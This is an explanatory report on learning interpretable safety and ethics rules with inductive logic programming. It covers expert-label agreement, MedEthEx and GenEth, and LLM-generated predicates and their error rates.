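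In recent studies of experts rating AI replies for safety, agreement ranged from poor to high. It was high in the vitamin D study, in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (on diabetic kidney disease), in *TAF-MED* (2026), which tests replies to people who say they intend to treat themselves, and in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026). Agreement was fairly good among the chemical and biological safety experts in *FUSE* (2026) and the mental health clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). It was only moderate in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) and in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria. It was poor among the psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human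 Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Raters | What they rated | Agreement on safety or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAF-MED* | 2 physicians | 1,200 replies | κ = 0.86 |
| *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* | 5 | 252 replies | κ = 0.85 |
| *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* | 5 | 220 replies | κ = 0.84 |
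| *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* | Panel of 14 | 64 tasks, two raters each | AC2 = 0.84 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, three per conversation | 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | α = 0.77 |
| *FUSE* | 3 experts | 50 defence transcripts and 50 harm responses | κ = 0.71 and 0.68 |
| *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* | 4 clinical evaluators | Health workers' replies with and without GPT's help | κ = 0.50 and 0.44 |
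| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | 2 clinicians | 50 replies | κ = 0.47 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 | ICC = 0.19 (severity of harm) and 0.16 (likelihood) |

These numbers are not strictly comparable. Kappa (κ) can be low when nearly all outputs are safe. If two clinicians each flag five of 100 replies as unsafe, and two of the flagged replies are the same, they agree on 94% of the replies, but κ is only 0.37. If they agreed on 94% but gave equal numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts, κ would be 0.88. This may partly explain why *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* found a κ for safety of 0.05 or less for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

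Experts can also agree on scores while disagreeing on verdicts. The experts in *FUSE* had ICCs of 0.91 and 0.85 for their numerical scores, noticeably higher than the κ for their verdicts. One expert was consistently stricter than the others. ILP usually learns from verdicts, so differences in the experts' thresholds can affect the rules it learns. In *TAF-MED*, 69 of the physicians' 94 disagreements involved a middle label between safe and unsafe. A tester who forces such cases into two categories creates conflicts that have little bearing on the clearly dangerous replies.

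### What a learner does with conflicting labels

If two clinicians give the same reply opposite labels, the predicates are identical in both examples, so every rule gets one of them wrong, and a learner that must fit every label finds no solution. The tester can settle the label beforehand, by discussion or majority vote, or use a learner that penalizes each error instead, which will tend to fit the label with the heavier penalty.

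Disagreement also limits how well any grader can score. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases from a medical benchmark in which 186 physicians judged whether AI replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Nearly all the cases had exactly two raters, so a majority vote could not settle the disagreements. On a split case, any verdict contradicts one of the two physicians, so even the best possible grader would match a randomly chosen physician only about 89% of the time.

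The sample-size bound changes too, because it assumes that the learned rule fits every label. A standard alternative for noisy labels is m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²). With this many labels, every permitted rule's error rate on the sample is probably within ε of its error rate on new labels from the same experts. For the 9,920 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires 645 labels instead of 122. If three experts label each output, they must give almost 2,000 verdicts in total.

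### Missing predicates and different values

Some conflicts come from careless labeling. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) excluded one physician's labels after that physician called 87.8% of one set of replies unsafe, compared with 5.8% of another, and gave almost identical reasons for 79 of 90 verdicts. The other two physicians agreed with each other on 97.1% of the replies they could judge. Removing the bad labels is the right solution here, because changing the predicates would only help the learner fit the mistakes.

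When a predicate is missing, two replies can have exactly the same predicates even though every clinician calls one safe and the other unsafe. Since the clinicians agree, the problem must lie in how the replies were described. Either the vocabulary lacks a predicate that would distinguish them or someone recorded a fact wrongly, and asking the clinicians what they noticed might reveal which.

When experts disagree about a single reply, they may be filling in missing facts differently. One may imagine a healthy adult taking the medicine while another imagines a frail patient. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. Where the medical question itself was ambiguous, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%. A tester could therefore reduce some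 disagreement by adding the patient's age or other medicines to the test case and recording them as predicates. Most of the disagreement would remain, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in it. No physician judged the same case twice, so the study can't rule out that some of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

Other disagreements are about values. Jafari and colleagues gave their three psychiatrists a shared scoring guide and a 90-minute calibration session, but agreement was still lowest on whether a reply set proper boundaries for an AI (ICC 0.087). One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought a reply only had to suggest professional help and avoid claiming to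 be therapy. The two could probably agree on whether a reply contained such a reminder. A predicate such as `says_it_is_ai` would therefore make their disagreement visible, but it would not determine whose standard a learner should adopt.

Bentley and colleagues got much better agreement on a similar subject, suicide risk. Their clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had provided crisis resources, and fixed instructions turned the answers into ratings. This is like agreeing on the predicates and the rule in advance. It probably made the ratings more consistent, but it also means the clinicians were partly applying the form's standard instead of their own. The form may not explain the whole difference, because the clinicians all worked for one company, whereas Jafari's team had chosen psychiatrists with different approaches. Even with the form, all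 three clinicians agreed on only 336 of 450 ratings, and the most common conflict was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

The tester could use ILP to investigate such conflicts, though nobody seems to have tried this on safety labels. The tester would learn a separate rule from each expert's labels, using the same predicates, and check each rule on held-out labels from that expert. If the rules predict their own experts' labels well but contradict one another, the experts probably have different standards. If no rule predicts an expert's labels well, the vocabulary may lack a predicate or the expert may be inconsistent. The tester can check for inconsistency by asking the expert to label some of the outputs again. Pooling labels from experts with different standards could produce a rule that none of them would accept, so the tester should either choose a standard openly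 or keep the separate rules and send outputs to a person when the rules conflict.

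## What happened when ethicists' judgements were turned into rules?

The oldest direct precedent for learning rules from a few expert verdicts comes from medical ethics. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that used ILP to learn how ethicists resolve one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx compared two actions instead of grading a text, but its designers also had few verdicts and wanted a rule that people could read.

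### MedEthEx: four cases out of 18

The team started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty wins. The team used three duties for this dilemma: nonmaleficence (not causing or allowing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning the patient is well informed and free of outside pressure, pain, irrational fear and the like. Otherwise it scores +1.

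The learner received four cases. The last column of the table shows the right action's scores minus the other action's scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Case | The patient refuses | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2 | A drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about it | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
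| 3 | Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4 | Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The verdicts came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist. Swapping the two actions in each case produced four negative examples. From these eight examples MedEthEx learned when one action is preferable to another. Writing Δ for the difference on a duty, and leaving out bounds that every case meets, it is preferable if any of these holds:

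- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

In words, the professional should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or beneficence severely.

A simpler method would give each duty a weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues argue that weights can't express how the duties interact, and their four cases support this. Let a, b and c be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Case 2 requires c > b and case 4 requires 2b > c, so b and c are positive. Case 3 requires a + b > c, and case 1 requires 3c > 4(a + b). Together these give 3c > 4c, which is impossible for positive c. But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +5 instead of +2, weights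 of 1, 1 and 1.5 would fit all four cases.

Three levels of preventable harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy give 18 possible cases, and the learned principle selects exactly one action in each. An ethicist could check all 18 verdicts in an afternoon, so the principle doesn't need sample-size theory to support it. Anderson and colleagues do not report asking anyone outside the project to check the verdicts.

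Such a check would be worthwhile, because some of the verdicts have no direct support in the labels. For example, if a refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some harm but wouldn't improve the patient's quality of life, the principle recommends trying again. The only training case with preventable harm and a less than autonomous refusal is case 3, and that patient would also lose a benefit. A principle that required both the harm and the lost benefit would have fitted the four cases equally well. The weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 also fit the four cases, but they favour accepting the refusal in this example. MedEthEx dropped the condition on benefit because its implementation favours constraining as few duties as possible. Many ethicists would probably agree with the result, but it came from the learner's language bias and search preferences.

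### GenEth: building the vocabulary along the way

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, present a more general system in which an ethicist enters cases one by one and adds features when they are needed. The system represents everything with integers:

- A feature, such as harm, has a positive value if it is present in an action and a negative one if it is absent. The size of the number gives the degree.
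- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. Its value shows how far an action satisfies or violates it.
- An action is a list of duty values.
- A case is the difference between two such lists, the preferred action's minus the other's. Reversing the subtraction gives a negative case.
- A principle is a set of alternatives, each of which is a list of lower bounds on the differences.

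Formally, action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

where Δdᵢ is the difference on duty i and vᵢ,ⱼ is its lower bound in alternative j. This is a rule set in which each alternative is a rule and each bound acts as a literal.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with a car that can take control from its driver. In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver in control. Subtracting the scores for taking control from those for the preferred action gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and reversing the subtraction gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with the lowest possible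 bounds on these differences, (−2, −2, −2), which cover both cases. It then raises the bounds until they no longer cover the negative case. Raising the third bound to −1 is enough, and gives the principle Δautonomy ≥ −1.

In case 2, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist prefers taking control. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The first principle gets both wrong, since it requires an autonomy difference of at least −1. GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds. Raising the bounds on lane and autonomy to −1 excludes both negative cases, but it also excludes the positive case just entered. GenEth therefore adds a second alternative to cover that one, and the principle becomes:

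(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

Four more cases follow, with two more duties: keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

| Case | Situation | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
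| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

From all six, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

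- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δcollision ≥ 1
- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
- Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1

A positive difference always means that the first action satisfies the duty better, so Δharm ≥ 1 means that it prevents more harm.

The vocabulary grows when cases contradict each other. If the ethicist had recorded only autonomy, the preferred action in case 5 and the rejected action in case 1 would each differ from the alternative by −2. No principle could fit both cases, because the same description would be right in one and wrong in the other. GenEth detects such contradictions and prompts the ethicist for a feature that distinguishes the cases, which here would be the speed limit. Sometimes the ethicist needs a wider scale instead of a new feature. For case 4, the scale for harm had to run from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1.

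This helps only if the ethicist happens to enter two cases that contradict each other, and until then a feature can stay missing. Adding any feature that separates the two cases also removes the contradiction, whether or not it is the morally relevant one.

### A tie between a lane and a life

The six-case principle is complete and consistent on its training cases, but it still fails on a simple choice.

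Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane. Compared with swerving, staying in the lane scores +2 on the lane duty and −4 on preventing imminent harm, with the other duties equal. Both numbers are within the ranges that GenEth had recorded. Since Δlane is at least 1, the first alternative makes staying in the lane preferable. When the comparison is reversed, swerving scores −2 on the lane duty and +4 on preventing imminent harm, so the third alternative makes swerving preferable. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, and GenEth's ranking method can at best treat them as equal.

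The mistake arose because Case 2 is the only case in the table with any difference on the lane duty, and nobody was in danger in that case. The learner could therefore fit the cases without attaching a condition about harm to Δlane ≥ 1. The rule about speed does have such a condition, because the ethicist had included the drive to the hospital. The same failure occurs whenever any two of the collision, lane and harm duties conflict. They do so in 256 of the 405 possible combinations of differences on these three duties, although many of the 256 might never occur on a road.

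Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything a driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding the pedestrian case would break the tie. But GenEth raises a bound only as far as the negative cases require, so it might add no more than Δharm ≥ −3 to the lane rule, and a choice with a harm difference of −2 would still end in a tie. Similarly, in the published run, one alternative had the bound Δharm ≥ −3 after case 4 and reached −1 only in the six-case version.

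### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which they gave five ethicists the same dilemmas as the system and compared the answers. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding a patient to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%.

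One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, with individual rates of agreement between 75% and 89%.

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases. For those, the principles return the verdicts they were learned from, so agreement shows that other ethicists accept the original labels. Only the remaining 11 questions test whether the principles extend to new cases, and Anderson and Anderson give no separate percentage for them. Given the totals, agreement among the four outside ethicists on those 11 could be anywhere from 61% to 100%.

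On each of the 28 questions, including the new ones, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system. No other set of answers could have scored higher than 88%, because the remaining 12% reflects disagreement among the ethicists themselves. But some of those majorities depended on the project's ethicist, who never dissented. The four outside ethicists gave 17 dissenting answers on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so they must have split two against two on six of them.

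The test result is modest. On each of 11 new questions, most of a small panel accepted the answer that the learned principles gave. Even if the questions had been a random sample, a perfect score on so few would be consistent with an error rate as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The questions were also spread over four separately learned principles. Only two concerned driving, one about a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit and the other about a driver who starts to brake for a hay bale. Neither involved a choice between staying in lane and avoiding harm to a person, so the test could not have revealed the tie.

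### Should ethicists' intuitions be the labels?

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to basing the labels on ethicists' intuitions. They point to experiments in which morally irrelevant details of a situation changed people's moral intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. Their support for the second point is weaker because, as they admit in a footnote, the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave as they say people should and doesn't study their intuitions directly.

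Hooker and Kim also object that the method gives no help where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson answer that machines should not make decisions in such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a serious problem for a self-driving car, but less so for a grader, which can send a disputed output to a person.

Hooker and Kim also object to the scoring. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They argue that the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. This assumes that the system adds up scores. The principle that MedEthEx learned does not, since an autonomy difference of 3 decides the case whatever the scores for the other two duties.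 But someone still has to decide which situations deserve a 3, and the learned principle doesn't specify how.

### Rules for customer-service replies

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, of the universities of L'Aquila and Bari, came closer to grading text in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. Companies' codes of conduct often require staff to be honest or accurate, but such words are too abstract to apply directly to a particular reply, so the researchers used ILP to learn more detailed rules from labelled replies. They also doubted that anyone can measure the importance of a duty on a scale from −2 to 2, so they described each reply with yes-or-no facts.

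In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee answers that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. The trainer labels this answer unethical because it uses a sensitive slogan to attract the customer. With two more unethical answers and two acceptable ones, the learner returned this rule:

`unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).`

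The rule is readable and sensible, but either of its two conditions alone would have fit the five labels. All three unethical answers use a sensitive slogan and are irrelevant, while both acceptable answers are relevant and use no such slogan. XHAIL, the ILP system used, is supposed to favor rules with fewer literals, so it is unclear why the rule includes both conditions. Two more labels could have shown whether both matter, one for an answer that mentions the environment because the customer asked about it and one for an irrelevant but harmless remark.

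Dyoub and colleagues then added two scenarios, and the system learned two more rules. One forbids giving a client's information to someone without authorisation, and the other forbids disparaging a competitor, even truthfully. The team reports that learning all three rules took 9.4 seconds but did not measure the rules' accuracy on new replies.

XHAIL has to relearn its rules from all the examples whenever a new one arrives. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, therefore switched to ILED, which revises its rules case by case, and applied it to a customer-service chatbot. The first case was an unethical answer that promoted a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. From this case alone, ILED learned a rule that classified every answer as unethical. The second case, an acceptable answer backed by evidence, led ILED to narrow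 the rule to answers without supporting evidence. After two more cases, ILED had a second rule for answers that spread a false belief.

In one of those cases, the trainer labelled as acceptable an answer that exploited the customer's emotions without spreading a false belief, so neither rule mentions emotions. Yet the paper also calls it unethical to manipulate customers by deliberately provoking fear or sadness. The predicate `exploitEmotions` doesn't distinguish such manipulation from an ordinary emotional appeal, so the learned rules would pass a manipulative answer as long as it was truthful and supported by evidence.

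This experiment was also small. The team wrote the examples by hand, several with placeholders such as `xxx` instead of an actual reply, and used no language model. Dyoub and colleagues report no accuracy figure and leave testing in real conversations to future work. Their 2020 overview, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argues for the approach again but adds no new experiment.

The group later applied the same method to robots that look after elderly people. In an example from *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a resident asks a robot to fetch insulin from another resident, who may be diabetic and need it. From six labelled events, the learner produced a rule that taking the insulin is unethical unless the robot has a record that the other person is not diabetic. The rule is cautious because the robot refuses when there is no record.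 If the predicate had been `diabetic` instead of `notdiabetic`, a rule that forbade taking insulin only from people recorded as diabetic would have let the robot take it from anyone whose condition was unknown. The learner did not compare the safety of these two versions, because the language bias allowed only `notdiabetic` and its negation as conditions, apart from the person and the time.

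## Where do the predicates come from, and what errors do they bring?

The robot's rule about insulin depended on a choice between `diabetic` and `notdiabetic` that people made before any learning began. Every learned rule depends on such choices, because an ILP learner receives only the facts extracted from an answer, not its text. Producing those facts involves choosing the vocabulary and recording which properties hold for each answer. People, programs and language models can do either task, and they make different mistakes.

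An expert can write a predicate as code. `short_reply` needs only a word count, and AutoSpec's rules for agents use a library of ready-made predicates. Anyone who can program can see exactly what such code measures. On free text, however, it usually measures wording. If a programmer defines `gives_dose` as a number followed by "mg", the predicate misses "give her half a tablet" and matches "this medicine comes in 500 mg tablets", which doesn't recommend a dose.

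An expert can instead write the predicate as a question, such as "Does the reply tell the user how much medicine to take?", and have an LLM answer it. The LLM can recognise half a tablet as a dose, but nobody can read the computation behind its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) discusses systems of this type, in which an LLM answers fixed questions and a developer's rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. The paper classes these systems as concept bottleneck models, which predict meaningful properties of an input ("concepts") and then predict the label from those properties. Most work on such models uses images, but a grader that applies a learned rule to an LLM's answers has the same structure and can fail in the same ways.

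An LLM can also propose the vocabulary. This saves the most expert time, but then no person has decided what each predicate should mean.

### Language models that design the language bias

Yang, Wu and Yue (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, gave both jobs to language models. Their system works as follows:

1. An LLM called the Actor reads a few training samples and proposes the predicates, along with limits on the length of a rule and the number of variables in it.
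2. Another LLM, the Critic, looks for missing, redundant or irrelevant predicates, while ordinary code checks the syntax. The Actor then revises its proposal, for at most five rounds.
3. A Translator LLM converts each text into facts.
4. MaxSynth, the noise-tolerant learner described earlier, learns the rules.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on two artificial tasks. In SHOES, each text describes a shoe's colour, material, style, price and comfort, and hidden rules determine whether the shoe is suitable for business. In ZENDO, each text describes a scene with several coloured pieces, and the hidden rules can involve relations, such as a small blue piece touching a red one. The main test used two hidden rules and three generated datasets, each with 100 samples, of which 20 were held out. They flipped 10% of the training labels. Each accuracy figure is therefore based on about 60 test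 cases across the three datasets.

In both baselines, an LLM writes the hypothesis. HypoGeniC states it in plain language, improves it using a bank of counterexamples, and has the same LLM apply it to new cases. Iterative Hypothesis Refinement (IHR) proposes, selects and refines hypotheses, and can write them as code. The table gives accuracy in per cent for SHOES, then ZENDO.

| Language model | Yang and colleagues | IHR | HypoGeniC |
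|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 / 76.7 | 96.7 / 50.0 | 51.7 / 73.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 / 81.3 | 98.3 / 60.0 | 75.0 / 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.3 / 81.3 | 95.0 / 46.7 | 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.9 / 80.0 | no result | 83.3 / 46.7 |

Yang and colleagues' method outperformed the others on ZENDO and on the average of the two tasks. They conclude that it does so consistently, but IHR was better on SHOES with every model for which IHR has a result. The comparison is also uneven, because in the ZENDO example they print, IHR receives the scene as structured data while the other two methods receive text.

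The choice of language model mattered little to their system, whereas HypoGeniC's accuracy on SHOES varied by more than 30 points between models. This is probably because the translation was easy. The shoe descriptions came from at most three templates, which state every attribute outright ("made of leather"), so the Translator mostly had to match words to predicates. Translation would probably be harder for medical replies, which rarely state that they are checking a patient's history.

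The noise tests also don't show what happens when the Translator makes mistakes, because Yang and colleagues deliberately added errors only to the labels, not to the facts. They flipped 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. Their system and IHR both got worse as the noise increased. HypoGeniC stayed roughly level but still scored lower than the other two at high noise.

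An example rule set in the paper has a different problem, which is that it omits conditions found in the hidden rules. It accepts a shoe that is expensive and formal, or one that is very comfortable and made of synthetic leather. The hidden rules also require the formal shoe to be black and made of leather, and the comfortable one to be casual. The example rule set would therefore accept an expensive red canvas formal shoe. The learner could have included `black` and `leather`, since both were in its vocabulary. But MaxSynth minimizes the number of literals plus the number of errors, so adding both conditions lowers the total only if it removes more than two errors.

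LLM2LAS uses a similar design with ILASP as the learner. Llama 3.3 70B turns each sentence of a short story into a logical fact and drafts the language bias, and ILASP learns rules for answering questions about the story. The researchers tested the system on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from simulated stories with a small vocabulary, using 1,000 training examples per task. It learned 15 tasks with perfect accuracy and no human help. For a task about counting the objects a person carries, the researchers had to supply the definition of counting because ILASP could not learn it effectively. With some help, the system also reached 97.8% on a task about relative positions. It failed on the remaining three tasks, one because the space of possible rules was too large and the other two mainly because they required several commonsense notions missing from the stories. Translation succeeded on all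 20 tasks, but the stories, like the shoe descriptions, used simple and uniform sentences.

### ADVENT: inventing predicates for poker hands

These systems mostly name properties that the text already states. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used LLMs to invent predicates for patterns not named in the data. The task was to learn nine types of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush, using Aleph. To stop the LLMs from recalling the rules of poker, the researchers disguised each hand as a train, with cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as loads. When asked about the data, the model they tested mistook it for a well-known train puzzle, but it recognised poker immediately when they used neutral names such as X₁ and X₂.

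In each round, the LLM sees five positive and two negative examples and proposes predicates, each with a definition in the logic programming language Prolog. Prolog runs the definitions on a sample of hands and lists the results for positive and negative examples separately. The LLM can then revise its proposal, for up to three rounds in total. Predicates that contribute to a successful rule go into a pool for later concepts.

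On its own, Aleph learned six of the nine concepts when each card had a fixed slot, and none when cards had no slots. A pair, for example, is two different cards of the same rank, and Aleph couldn't express "different" without the slots. When an LLM invented the predicates in a single attempt, Aleph learned the right rule in 58% of trials, averaged over seven models including GPT-5-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Having the LLM criticise its own predicates raised this to 73%, and showing it Prolog's results raised it to 80%. For one model, QwQ-32B, self-criticism lowered the success rate from 62% to 49%. Without the pool, success fell from 80% to 67%.

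Testing a predicate on examples worked better, on average, than asking a model for its opinion of it. This is encouraging, but Prolog can evaluate a predicate about cards exactly, while it can't run `checks_history` on a paragraph of medical advice. The equivalent test for free text needs people to supply the right answers.

### A needed predicate is missing

Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of fictional robots to measure how much an incomplete vocabulary reduces accuracy. A known formula assigned each robot to one of two types according to its body parts, including whether its feet were pointy or flat. In one version of the task, the vocabulary had no predicate for pointy feet, only predicates for the six specific foot shapes that appeared in training. Test robots could also have any of four other shapes. For robots with those shapes, every foot predicate was false, so the model could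 not represent whether their feet were pointy. Even after the researchers corrected every predicate in the vocabulary, accuracy was only 77% on these robots, compared with 92% on the rest. With the right vocabulary, the figures were 91% and 93%. A medical vocabulary that lists individual opioids could fail in the same way when a chatbot recommends one that is not on the list.

ADVENT checks for this problem automatically by running a quick search from a few sampled positive examples. If every rule it finds covers only the example the search started from, ADVENT treats the vocabulary as inadequate and prompts the LLM for new predicates. The check is sensible, but it would not help with the eight medication replies. `short_reply` covers all four unsafe ones, so a vocabulary containing it would pass even with no medically relevant predicate.

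Asking an LLM to suggest better predicates may not help either. On the robots, a standard concept bottleneck model reached 84.5% accuracy with the right concepts and 72.7% with concepts chosen by an LLM. Replacing the model's estimates of the LLM-chosen concepts with their true values reduced accuracy to 64.1%. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this further drop to leakage, meaning that the estimated probabilities carried information about the image beyond the concepts themselves. The yes-or-no facts that ILP uses carry much less of this extra information. But an LLM's answer to a borderline question about `checks_history` may still depend on how dangerous the whole reply looks, in which case the predicate would partly repeat the LLM's own verdict.

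### A predicate is answered wrongly

Consider a rule with three literals:

`unsafe(A) :- gives_dose(A), not checks_history(A), not refers_to_pharmacist(A).`

Suppose an LLM answers each of the three predicates correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that all three answers are right is 0.95³ = 0.857, or about 86%. More generally, if a rule uses m predicates, each with error rate ε, the probability of at least one wrong answer is:

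1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

Skirzyński and colleagues use this formula for a benchmark in which a model checks completed Sudoku grids. A grid is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. When they lowered the image resolution, the model's accuracy on each condition fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of grids with at least one wrong answer rose from a quarter to more than half.

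The 86% assumes that the LLM's errors are independent. The share of replies with all three answers right could be as high as 95%, if errors on the three answers always occurred on the same replies, or as low as 85%, if no reply had more than one error.

The LLM's wrong answers don't always change the verdict, but they are more likely to make the grader miss a dangerous reply than flag a safe one. A dangerous reply of the kind this rule describes satisfies all three literals, so any error stops the rule from firing. The grader therefore misses 14% of these replies, even if a clinician agrees with every word of the rule. If a safe reply satisfies two of the literals but not the third, the rule fires only when the LLM gets that one predicate wrong and the other two right, which happens 0.05 × 0.95² = 4.5% of the time. If the reply fails two literals, the probability is only about 0.2%. Each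 exception that the clinician adds with "not" requires another correct answer and so increases the number of misses.

Adding rules has the opposite effect. Suppose a rule set has ten such rules with separate predicates, and each rule needs only one wrong predicate answer to fire on a safe reply. At least one rule will then fire on that reply 37% of the time.

These errors also interfere with learning. Even if the clinician's labels are perfect, the correct rule will appear to miss 14% of the unsafe replies. A learner that must fit every label would reject it, and one that tolerates errors may select another rule whose predicates the LLM answers more reliably. `short_reply` has an advantage because a program can count words without mistakes.

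Average accuracy also doesn't show which predicates the errors affect. In another robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a model's predicates using answers from an LLM and from a simulated expert. Both were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's answers produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, and the LLM's only 11%. Many of the LLM's errors were about whether a robot had knees. This predicate needed correcting most often, and the LLM did no better than chance on it. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for this predicate alone, the results swapped too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole and Passerini, 2025) reports a related problem with using large pretrained models to label concepts in place of experts. On some tasks, the models' labels differed noticeably from the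 experts', and concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with other measures of concept quality.

### The name promises more than the predicate measures

Yu and colleagues present this rule as one of ADVENT's successes:

`one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).`

The invented predicate, accurately named `has_duplicate_rank`, holds whenever two cards in the hand have the same rank. Three of a kind and a full house also meet this condition, so the `one_pair` rule would classify both as one pair, and its name now means "at least one pair". No example in the experiment contradicted the rule, because the researchers drew the negative examples for each concept only from lower-ranked hands, and a hand that ranks below one pair has no two cards of the same rank.

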